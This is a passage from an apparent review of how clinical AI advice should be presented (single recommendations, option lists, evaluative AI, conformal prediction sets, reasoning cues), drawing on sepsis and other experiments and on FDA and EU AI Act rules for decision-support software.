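| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | |

The formula would have predicted a different order. Physicians were right 47.1% of the time and the system 31.8% of the time. With those figures and the same invented values of *a* and *b* as before, strong advice would lower accuracy by about one percentage point and weak advice would raise it by about two. The researchers had also expected the less prescriptive forms to protect physicians from poor advice.

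Only one difference between the forms was statistically significant. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment did better than those who saw options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). They also did better than physicians who saw options to consider, but that difference could have been due to chance.

In the main analysis, physicians given any form of advice did not do significantly better than unaided physicians. Recommending a treatment came closest, with an odds ratio of 1.69, but the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.077). Physicians given a recommendation did do better than unaided physicians in a secondary analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice and also accepted plans that were merely good enough. That result is encouraging, but it came from one of several alternative analyses.

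The headline figures also use a different measure from the one planned. The researchers had registered an analysis of the full 1-to-7 scores, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. On the registered measure, showing the recommended treatment still did better than showing options to avoid, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The experiment is therefore better evidence that the less prescriptive forms failed to help than that recommendations work well.

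The right answers were uncertain too. The specialists discussed 28 of the 88 scores because they initially disagreed by more than three points, and for some patients even the best plan scored only 5. Agreement among five specialists is a reasonable standard for a written case, but it doesn't show which patients would have survived. The participants were mostly academic lung specialists who had agreed to join an AI study. All six cases were complex, so the results may not apply to ordinary sepsis, where the model was more accurate.

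### Using part of a wrong recommendation

Physicians who saw poor recommendations did much better than if they had followed them. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute much of this to adaptation, in which a physician takes part of a recommendation and changes the rest.

They placed the plans on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A plan was a neighbour of the recommendation if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For the invented septic woman, the recommendation was norepinephrine and no more fluid. If her physician gave norepinephrine with half a litre of fluid, that would be a neighbouring plan.

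| Plan the physician chose | Without AI | With a recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| A neighbouring plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| A neighbouring plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The first row suggests some over-reliance, because the shift towards the recommended plan was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The other two rows suggest that physicians were still selective. Compared with unaided physicians, they chose neighbouring plans less often when the advice was good and more often when it was poor. The increase with poor advice was not significant alone (*p* = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts was (*p* < 0.001).

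Physicians tended to accept the fluid part of the AI's plan and adjust the vasopressors. For a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia, for example, the share who added a vasopressor and gave no fluid was 18 percentage points higher with the recommendation than without AI. That treatment was close to, but not the same as, the one the AI recommended.

Physicians described similar reasoning in the earlier think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues. One read a recommendation to add a second vasopressor and decided to give fluid first, then add the drug only if the fluid didn't work. Another disagreed with advice to withhold vasopressors and, in working out why, thought of a possible diagnosis, kidney failure caused by liver disease, that supported giving them. The advice helped both physicians, though neither followed it as it stood.

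In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier experiment with 24 intensive care clinicians, participants fully agreed with senior physicians' usual choice in 63% of decisions without AI and 50% with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the usual choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, but they fit the idea that advice can move clinicians to a plan that is neither the usual one nor the AI's.

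Many measures of reliance would miss this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's, with the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it. A hospital that recorded only whether physicians accepted or overrode each recommendation would count every adapted plan as an override, although the recommendation may have shaped it.

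Adaptation adds a third term to the formula. When the expert and the system are both wrong, advice may still lead her to a right answer that neither had proposed. If this happens in a share *c* of such cases, it adds:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)*c*

In 150 of 1,000 cases, the hypothetical expert and the system that is right half the time are both wrong. If strong advice leads her to the right answer in a fifth of these, she gains 30 right answers, which cancels the loss of 30 calculated earlier.

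The size of *c* depends on where the right answer lies. In the sepsis experiment, when the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away (odds ratio 48, 95% confidence interval 14 to 173). This is partly because the AI's mistakes on the six grids often fell close to a good plan. If the AI had recommended large volumes of fluid for patients who needed diuretics, moving one step from its advice would not have helped them. Moving partway towards wrong advice can also do harm, as it did when pathologists shifted their estimates towards an incorrect tumour-cell figure and crossed the 25% threshold.

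The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain an unexpected result. It gives a plausible reason why the recommendation did well, which an experiment could test by varying how far the advice was from the best plan.

### Why the three results differ

Participants in the crisis-call task could only send medical help or the police, so they could not adapt the AI's advice. Anyone who doubted it had to accept it or do the opposite. If a participant and the AI were both wrong, their answers matched, and nothing prompted the participant to think again. The sepsis task had at least 14 possible answers, so physicians could use part of the advice in many ways.

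The errors also differed in kind, and the trial of alerts had none to catch. The biased AI's mistakes varied with race and religion, but participants saw each call only once, with one identity attached, so they could not compare how it treated different men. Physicians, by contrast, could check a questionable sepsis plan against the patient's blood pressure, oxygen needs and urine output.

Lists helped with pain relief but not with sepsis, perhaps because the sepsis lists took more effort to read. A physician can treat several similar anti-inflammatory drugs as one suggestion, but the sepsis options could contradict each other. One physician wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." All eight physicians who commented that the AI added to their burden had seen one of the two lists. Five of the seven who wrote that the AI made them rethink the case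 had seen a single recommendation, perhaps because a short recommendation left them more attention for the patient.

These comments were few and voluntary, and physicians rated the three displays about equally usable. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw ranked alternatives than when they had no AI. But the alternatives always came last, so tiredness or the order of the displays may have contributed. An experiment that recorded reading time for each form would be a better test.

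The sepsis results suggest that a list isn't safer simply because it leaves the choice to the physician. When the advice was poor, physicians picked one of the listed options to consider in 17.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians picked the same plans in 1.8%. When a list of options to avoid wrongly included good plans, the share of physicians choosing those plans also changed for the worse, falling from 15.5% to 4.1%.

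The results provide much less evidence about descriptive advice. Even the lists of options to avoid named treatments, and no group saw only a risk of death or a summary of the patient's condition. No group saw evidence for and against each option, as in evaluative AI, or a prediction set built to contain the right answer at a stated rate. The crisis-call experiment tested a pure description but did not score accuracy. So none of the three experiments compared a description, a list and a recommendation on the same cases with a known right answer, which is the comparison most needed to test the principle.

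In the meantime, Sivaraman and colleagues propose showing the recommendation first and letting physicians open the other options. They also suggest marking complex cases, so that physicians know when to be more careful. They tested neither idea. Complex cases would be hard to mark with their own measures. Two of these identified cases where the model did significantly worse, but one of the two applied to 40% of patients, and physicians who saw a warning that often might soon stop reading it.

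## Showing evidence or a set of possible answers instead of one answer

The experiments on crisis calls, pain relief and sepsis compared different forms of ready-made advice. Other designs leave more of the reasoning to the expert. Evaluative AI shows evidence for and against an option the user is considering. A prediction set is a shortlist of possible answers. Reasoning cues are separate facts and estimates that the user must combine.

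### Evidence about the user's own hypothesis

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed evaluative AI and introduced it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what he thinks the right answer is, even when unsure, and then gives his reasons. Prudence asks what you plan to do, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. This doesn't show that people decide better with Prudence. The ratings in the cognitive forcing experiment showed that preference can be a poor guide.

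Miller argues that a recommendation fixes the user's attention on one answer, and that the usual explanations make this worse. These explanations give reasons for the recommended answer and against the others, so a physician who favours another diagnosis never sees the evidence for it. He also draws on research finding that experts tend to use intuition to identify a few likely options and then examine them one by one, and that good decision makers look for evidence for and against each option. Evaluative AI is meant to help with that search. Miller recommends it for important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to explore.

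One way to measure the evidence is by its weight:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a finding is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, its weight is positive and the finding supports the hypothesis. A finding with a negative weight counts against the hypothesis, and one with a weight of zero makes no difference.

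Suppose the septic woman's physician wonders whether her heart failure has become acutely worse, and initially puts the chance at 20%. That is odds of 0.25, or one to four. He then learns that she has been sleeping upright, which in this invented example is six times as likely if her heart failure is worse. But her ankles aren't swollen, which is half as likely if it is worse. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives:

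0.25 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%. With natural logarithms, the two weights are +1.79 and −0.69. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so software can draw each finding as a bar and the physician can add up the bars.

The bars can mislead him if he forgets the hypothesis's starting probability. Here they add up to +1.10, which supports the hypothesis, but it is still more likely to be false than true because it started at only 20%.

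Adding the weights also assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the woman also wakes breathless at night, and this finding too has a likelihood ratio of 6. Counting it separately raises the odds to 4.5, a probability of 82%. But if nearly all patients who sleep upright also wake breathless, and hardly any others do, the new finding adds almost nothing and the probability should stay at about 43%.

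### Two experiments on evaluative AI

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluative AI on 302 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

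One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which answer it supported. The evaluative AI group saw evidence for and against all three price ranges, but no answer.

Participants also said how likely each price range was, and the researchers calculated a Brier score from these probabilities. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a participant gave and the outcome, so lower is better. For example, someone who is 80% sure of an answer scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

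| | AI's answer with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative AI group had significantly better Brier scores than both other groups, but the improvement was small. Someone who always gave their answer a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any group. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether any of the displays was better than no AI.

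Evaluative AI reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points compared with a recommendation, but increased under-reliance by about seven. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the two rates stayed the same and every avoided error became a right answer, evaluative AI would be more accurate only when the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. Some avoided errors probably became different errors, which would lower that threshold. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time, which favoured evaluative AI.

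Participants who saw evidence without an answer could still all make the same mistake. In a follow-up, 95 other participants explained their choices. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this display chose medium, but the price was high. Le and colleagues call such misleading evidence "deceptive evidence".

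*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant benefit. In the experiment, 375 members of the public in Germany estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics including age, education and part-time work. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample.

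The evidence showed how much each characteristic raised or lowered the AI's estimate. In the evaluative AI group, participants pressed one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

| Help available | Average Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
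| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The AI alone had a Brier score of 0.178. The differences between the groups' scores were not statistically significant, but the result may still count against evaluative AI. The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, and its gap from the recommendation group was about three times the standard error. That would be strong evidence if Kornowicz had planned only this comparison, but it is weaker because this was the largest of ten possible gaps, especially since each score came from just four judgements.

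Kornowicz concludes that participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. They opened most of it, and 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group looked at both sides every time. But only 55% of the group mentioned any of the characteristics when they described how they had decided, compared with 92% of unaided participants. Some of the group may have left part of the thinking to the AI.

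The two experiments may disagree partly because of the AI's accuracy. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, and the house-price results imply that evaluative AI stops helping near that level. The income question also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and participants had no overlooked answer to discover.

Miller's argument depends on experts who can think of good hypotheses and judge evidence about them, but the participants in these two experiments had no special knowledge of house prices or incomes.

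### Evaluative AI for clinicians

A clinical version is harder to build because it has to find evidence that clinicians recognise. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from images. The user picks one of seven diagnoses, and the tool marks features of the image that support or count against it. One version uses features that dermatologists have already named, such as irregular streaks. Another finds its own features and labels them only by number, so the user has to work out what "Feature 3" means from five example images.

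Both versions classified lesions about as accurately as the ordinary image classifiers they were built on, so a tool can measure evidence without losing much accuracy. The researchers tested the tool only on images, so the results don't show whether dermatologists would diagnose better with it.

The study by Fregosi and colleagues includes both clinicians and medical students. Each participant diagnoses five cases with a single recommendation, then five with two competing diagnoses. Everyone follows the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference between the two halves. The design also differs from Miller's because the system chooses both diagnoses and gives arguments for each. A physician may find evidence against one diagnosis more useful than persuasive arguments for both.

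### How a prediction set is built

A prediction set gives the user a shortlist of diagnoses, such as pneumonia and heart failure, instead of a single one. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen average rate. It works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability.

Suppose a hospital wants its sets to miss the true diagnosis in no more than 10% of cases. It needs a group of calibration cases, which are patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records it did not use to train the model. With 99 of them, it would proceed as follows:

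1. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way, and put each one that scores at or below the cut-off into the set.

The general rule for *m* calibration cases and an error rate α is to take the score in position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

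If the 90th score is 0.85, the set will include every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a breathless patient, the model might give pneumonia 55%, heart failure 25%, a blood clot in the lungs 16% and asthma 4%. The set would contain the first three. If the model gave another patient a 92% chance of pneumonia, the set would contain only pneumonia. Sets therefore tend to be longer when the model is less certain.

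The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with theirs. In 90 of those places, the score is at or below the cut-off, so the set includes her true diagnosis. This is true even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces long sets that don't help much.

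### Why the guarantee is only an average

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set containing diseases B and D at 95% confidence, and describes this as a 95% probability that the disease is one of the two. The method guarantees only that about 95% of the sets it produces will contain the right answer, but the paper's description is easy to misread as a guarantee about the particular patient.

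The difference matters most for rare conditions. In a group of 1,000 patients, 900 might have common conditions and 100 a rare one. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 of the common cases and 45 of the rare ones, they achieve the promised 90% coverage overall but miss the rare condition in 55 of the 100 people who have it.

A hospital could calibrate separately for each condition, but for a 10% error rate it would need at least nine cases of each. With fewer, it would have to include that condition in every set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) explores a compromise, using simulated experts who always recognise the right answer when it is in the set. The compromise raised accuracy for the worst-served categories and lowered it only slightly for the best-served ones, but real physicians will sometimes choose wrongly from a set that contains the right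 answer.

The average rate depends on which calibration cases a hospital uses. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%. A larger sample narrows that range. If the hospital later treats different kinds of patients, the guarantee does not apply until the hospital recalibrates.

A set also leaves out how likely each diagnosis is, which the physician may need to know. In the breathless patient's set, a clot with a 16% chance looks the same as one with a 60% chance, though the physician might want a scan at 16% and immediate treatment at 60%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single defined best way to use a set in a decision. The hospital could show the probabilities too, but only if they are accurate, and conformal prediction doesn't correct them.

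### Experts who cannot leave the set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that people can benefit from seeing a set of possible answers without being forced to choose from it. But Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed requiring experts to choose from the set, so that they do not have to work out when to trust the system. The system's designers choose an error rate, which determines how often the right answer is missing from the set and how many answers the set contains.

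Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. Their 2,751 online participants made 194,407 choices in total, sorting distorted photographs of everyday things into 16 categories, such as chair, clock or boat. On their own, people were right 76% of the time, while the AI's top answer was right about 85% of the time.

In the strict version, participants had to choose an answer from the set. In the lenient version, the researchers encouraged them to do so but let them select "Other" and choose a different category. People using the strict version were consistently more accurate across the range of error rates that gave competitive results.

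This is surprising because the strict version guarantees a wrong answer whenever the set omits the right one. But it can still produce more right answers overall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer, and people choosing from those sets are right 80% of the time. If they may answer from outside the set and do so in 5% of the 900 cases, they lose about 36 right answers (80% of 45). This freedom improves accuracy only if they find the right answer in more than 36 of the 100 cases where the set omits it. Those cases are likely to be hard for people as well as for the AI.

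The result challenges the principle that a system should inform and not dictate, because stronger control led to better decisions in this experiment. Restricting experts to a set of answers controls them more than a recommendation does, since they cannot record an answer outside the set. They can still use their own reasoning, but only to choose among the answers that the system allows.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter for medicine. Its participants were less accurate than the AI and had no information that it lacked, so there were no broken-leg cases. A physician who knew a decisive fact missing from the record couldn't use it if the set left out the right diagnosis. Mislabelling a photograph is also harmless, and accuracy counts every mistake equally. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for tests with experts such as doctors.

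A hospital could make confinement safer by choosing a lower error rate. With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 1%, the cut-off becomes the largest calibration score, so the sets grow longer. Longer sets would lose some of the benefit, because on all but the easiest images people were more accurate with shorter sets that still contained the right answer. The hospital could also let a senior colleague permit a physician to choose an answer outside the set, which would turn confinement into a hard stop.

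Finding the best error rate requires separate experiments. The researchers' method starts with one cut-off and uses each answer to infer what would have happened with others. For instance, if someone picks the right answer from a set of five, the method assumes they would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. With 120 possible cut-offs, about seven answers can then replace 120. But the method needs the true answer each time, and in a hospital it would sometimes apply a poor cut-off to a real patient.

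### Eight kinds of reasoning cue

Sivaraman and colleagues took a broader approach in the think-aloud study of sepsis treatment. They treated each display as a collection of reasoning cues, which are separate pieces of AI-derived information that can influence someone's thinking. They joined six intensive care teams on morning rounds and interviewed clinicians about their hardest cases. Then they built seven displays from eight kinds of cue for the 25 physicians to use.

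All the cues came from one model, which found the 100 earlier patients most similar to the current one.

| Cue | What it showed | How it affected physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Typical features | What the patient had in common with similar patients | No visible effect |
| Unusual features | How the patient differed from them | Looked for more evidence and revised their assessment |
| Risk score | How often similar patients died or later needed vasopressors | Became more confident after a high or low score; gathered more information after a middling one |
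| Risk under each plan | Whether patients who received a given plan did better or worse | Chose between plans, or questioned their own |
| Frequency of a plan | How many similar patients received it | Felt reassured if it was common; reconsidered if it was rare |
| Consensus | Whether more than 60% of similar patients received the same plan | Followed it, rejected it with reasons, or saw that practice varied |
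| Mention of a plan | That a treatment was possible | Considered it |
| Recommended plan | The plan that appeared best | Accepted, adapted or rejected it |

The cue about unusual features shows how a description can change a decision without pushing towards a particular treatment. One display showed that a woman in her sixties had a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluid. But a recent heart scan in her notes had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue looked for further signs and decided she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre.

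Cues about other clinicians' choices can be more troublesome because they show how common a treatment was, not whether it worked. One physician planned to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that almost nobody had done this and looked for another plan. In another case, many physicians were choosing between vasopressors and fluid for a woman in her eighties. Everyone who saw that most clinicians had not used vasopressors gave her fluid. But the clinicians who originally treated her had done the opposite by giving her diuretics. We don't know which treatment was better for her, and the cue didn't help physicians find out.

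Surprising information sometimes led to new ideas. A display showed one physician that similar patients did best when clinicians stopped both fluids and vasopressors. This puzzled her until she thought of propofol, a sedative that can lower blood pressure. If propofol was causing the patient's low blood pressure, the patient might be less ill than the physician had thought. The physician still gave some fluid but planned to stop treatment if the patient improved.

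The researchers designed the study to reveal patterns of reasoning, so they did not score the decisions. Each display combined several cues, and only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient. The later experiment with 228 physicians scored decisions, but it tested recommendations and lists of options rather than most of these cues.

### When the options look equal

Physicians concluded that several treatments were reasonable when they saw that the predicted risks did not differ meaningfully between plans, or that earlier clinicians had not agreed on one. They were then more likely to commit to a plan instead of starting with a small trial treatment, though they accepted that other plans were possible. One physician said, "You've just got to, like, choose one and go with it."

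This can be useful under true equipoise, because it spares the physician from searching for a difference that nobody has found. But a display that shows no difference does not establish equipoise. If half of the 100 similar patients received each treatment and about 30% died overall, the death rates would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a treatment that saved one extra patient in ten would usually show no significant advantage.

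Disagreement among earlier clinicians is also weak evidence that the options are equally good. They may have disagreed because their patients differed in ways the model missed, or because some were wrong. A safer display would show how many patients received each treatment and the range of differences compatible with the data. The physician could then distinguish treatments that are probably about the same from those with too few patients to compare, and might sensibly keep to a small trial of fluid in the second case.

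### The time and skill each design requires

Evaluative AI requires the user to think of the right hypothesis. If the physician never considers a clot in the lungs, he won't ask for evidence about one. Once he has a hypothesis, he needs to remember how likely it was to begin with and notice when two findings are the same evidence. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who could request evidence took about ten seconds longer per judgement than those with no help. A clinical case would probably take much longer, because the physician would also have to compare the evidence with the patient.

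A prediction set can supply hypotheses that the physician has missed, and Le and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to direct users to the ones worth exploring. The physician could start with a set of three diagnoses and read the evidence on each, but he would still have to know when to look beyond the set. If he could choose only from the set, he would no longer have to make that judgement, but the hospital would be responsible for deciding how many missed diagnoses to accept in return for shorter lists.

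Reasoning cues probably require the most expertise, because the user must decide which ones matter and how they fit together. They are also easy to ignore. Physicians in the think-aloud study saw little use for them, except as confirmation, in decisions that already follow a protocol, such as starting antibiotics when they first suspect sepsis. They were more interested in help with choices that vary between physicians, such as how much fluid to give. Even then, some wanted to examine the case themselves before reading a description of it. One physician said she would think harder about a flagged heart rate only if her initial treatment wasn't working, so a cue may be most useful some hours after the software first displays it.

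## Where law separates support from direction

The difference between informing and directing can be a matter of degree in an experiment, but regulators have to classify each product as one or the other because different duties apply. US courts that admit risk scores in sentencing and governments that write weapons policy face versions of the same problem.

### Four criteria in US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. Companies often need its clearance or approval before they can sell a device. In December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

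1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
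4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The guidance isn't binding, and companies may take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

The first criterion depends on the kind of data the software analyses, whatever form its advice takes, so software that classifies a photograph of a mole is a device even if it recommends nothing. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern.

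The third criterion comes closest to the principle that a system should inform, not dictate. The FDA accepts software meant to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, but not software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Software fails the criterion if it provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". A single suggested diagnosis counts as a specific output, even when the physician can freely reject it.

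The fourth criterion concerns the physician's own reasoning. Two of the FDA's examples are ranked lists of treatments based on outcomes in clinical studies. The list of cancer drugs meets the criterion because the physician can read the studies and see which of them best match the patient. The list of depression treatments fails because the software provides neither the full study reports nor the best matches, so the physician cannot check the ranking.

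### One answer or several

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about single answers. According to the text reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the agency reasoned that users who see one answer are more likely to accept it without considering other information than users who see a list. The agency also counted a risk score as a specific output, so software that gave a patient's risk of heart disease and named no action failed the third criterion, even though software that ranked treatments for the same patient could meet it.

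In January 2026 the FDA made an exception for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software meets the other criteria, the agency intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the rules for devices. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes such software as potentially "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, state more precisely that the software still fails the third criterion but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. The result for developers is the same for now, but the agency can change its policy.

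The table assumes that the software meets the other criteria, except in the last row.

| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments | Exempt | Exempt |
| One treatment, when no other is appropriate | Device | Device, but the FDA does not plan to enforce the rules |
| One treatment, when several are appropriate | Device | Device |
| Risk score | Device | No general rule; the FDA does not plan to enforce the rules in several examples |
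| Alarm for a life-threatening condition | Device | Device |

The law firm Covington notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The agency's examples suggest a loose reading. One program assigns each patient with chronic back pain to either conservative care or a surgical specialist, and another recommends a particular antibiotic. Physicians could reasonably disagree about many of these patients. If an option counts as the only appropriate one whenever the software selects it, the condition excludes almost nothing. If physicians must broadly agree on the option, software that gives a single recommendation when several are reasonable would remain a regulated device. This stricter reading fits the principle better, because a single answer conceals the most in those cases.

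The clinical experiments give little support to the 2022 preference for lists. Listing several options did not improve on a single recommendation in the sepsis experiment, and it influenced physicians more strongly in the trial of pain treatments. This evidence makes the FDA's change defensible, although Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

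### Urgent decisions

The FDA notes that automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The agency says the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice.

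In 2022 the FDA had also made urgency part of the third criterion. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that urgency now belongs to the fourth, although many of the agency's examples of urgent software still fail both criteria. As Covington notes, the move changes little in practice, and developers still have no definition of an urgent decision. The FDA may choose not to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but this does not apply to software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It is unclear from the guidance how the FDA would treat a prediction about the next week.

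Cooley criticises the agency for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by an aeronautics institute. That is weak support, but newer evidence also backs the concern. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells relied on the AI more under a countdown, and also benefited from it more. This is a reason to test software for urgent decisions carefully before anyone uses it.

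Device regulation is meant to provide such a test. The FDA allows software that directs clinicians or supports urgent decisions, but it requires more of the checking to be done before the software is sold, when there is time for it.

For the septic woman with heart failure, any of the six forms of output would probably make the software a device, because her physician has to act quickly. The FDA lists a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices. It also describes exempt software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. Both could influence how much fluid a patient receives, but in the second case the physician has time to think.

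### A ranked list with an obvious winner

Suppose a program ranks three drugs for a patient with newly diagnosed arthritis and gives them suitability scores of 94, 31 and 28 out of 100. Any physician would read this as recommending the first drug, yet a ranked list can meet the third criterion. If the program showed only the first drug, it would fail that criterion unless the other two were inappropriate. A developer could therefore make a regulated program exempt by adding two weak alternatives to its recommendation.

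The FDA could argue that the scores show an intention to direct the physician, but intention is hard to prove when the product's label describes the drugs as options to consider. The fourth criterion is harder to evade because the developer would have to explain the ranking well enough for the physician to review it. She might then discover that the first drug ranks highest because of studies in patients much younger than hers, and choose the second. Explaining the ranking this way protects her judgement better than merely listing more drugs.

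### An insulin system that acts within limits

UpDoc (2026), a Californian company, announced in June that the FDA had cleared its software, which uses language models to deal directly with patients. In the company's example, the blood glucose of a patient with type 2 diabetes is drifting out of range. The system detects the trend, starts adjusting the insulin dose within physician-approved limits, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the patient's file, all without an appointment.

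This software is a device because it isn't only for professionals. The FDA gives a similar example, a program that calculates insulin doses for patients. That program fails the third criterion because its user is not a professional, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

Whether UpDoc's system informs or directs depends on which person we consider. For example, a physician might allow changes of up to two units at a time and a daily dose between 16 and 30 units. When the system tells her patient to go from 20 units to 22, he is expected to do it, so the system is directing him. The physician set the limits and delegated the choice of a dose within them to the system.

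The physician's limits rule out a dose of 40 units, but 22 could still be too much on a day when a stomach infection keeps the patient from eating. A nurse on the telephone might ask about that, and so might a language model, but the physician would not be there to notice if the model didn't ask. The delegation is safest when the patient could tolerate every dose in the range even if the system misses something.

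UpDoc says its product supports doctors rather than replacing them, and also that it completes tasks autonomously on their behalf. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the physician keeps control of the policy but gives up control of individual doses. The principle, as usually stated, concerns individual decisions, so the system departs from it.

The FDA does not always require even this much involvement. DreaMed (2026), an Israeli company, announced in September that the agency had cleared MODI, an app that recommends insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes. No clinician has to set the initial doses or approve each change. The app's recommendations are prescriptive advice because patients can disregard them, but patients may have no expert judgement to compare them with.

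### The power to override in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the relationship between the system and its user more directly. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
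- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The 2024 Act included medical devices in this second group.

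Article 14 mainly protects the freedom to refuse. In the sepsis example, the default order for norepinephrine would probably comply, since the physician can cancel it. The locked order would not comply if she is the person in charge of oversight. But the hospital might comply by giving that role to the head of the unit, who can release the order, and the physician at the bedside would then have no more power than before.

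The Act also does not prevent a system from pushing its user towards one answer. It relies on users' awareness to limit the effect, which may not be enough. In the trial in Pakistan, even physicians trained to evaluate a language model's output did worse when some of its recommendations contained errors.

### When a score counts as a decision

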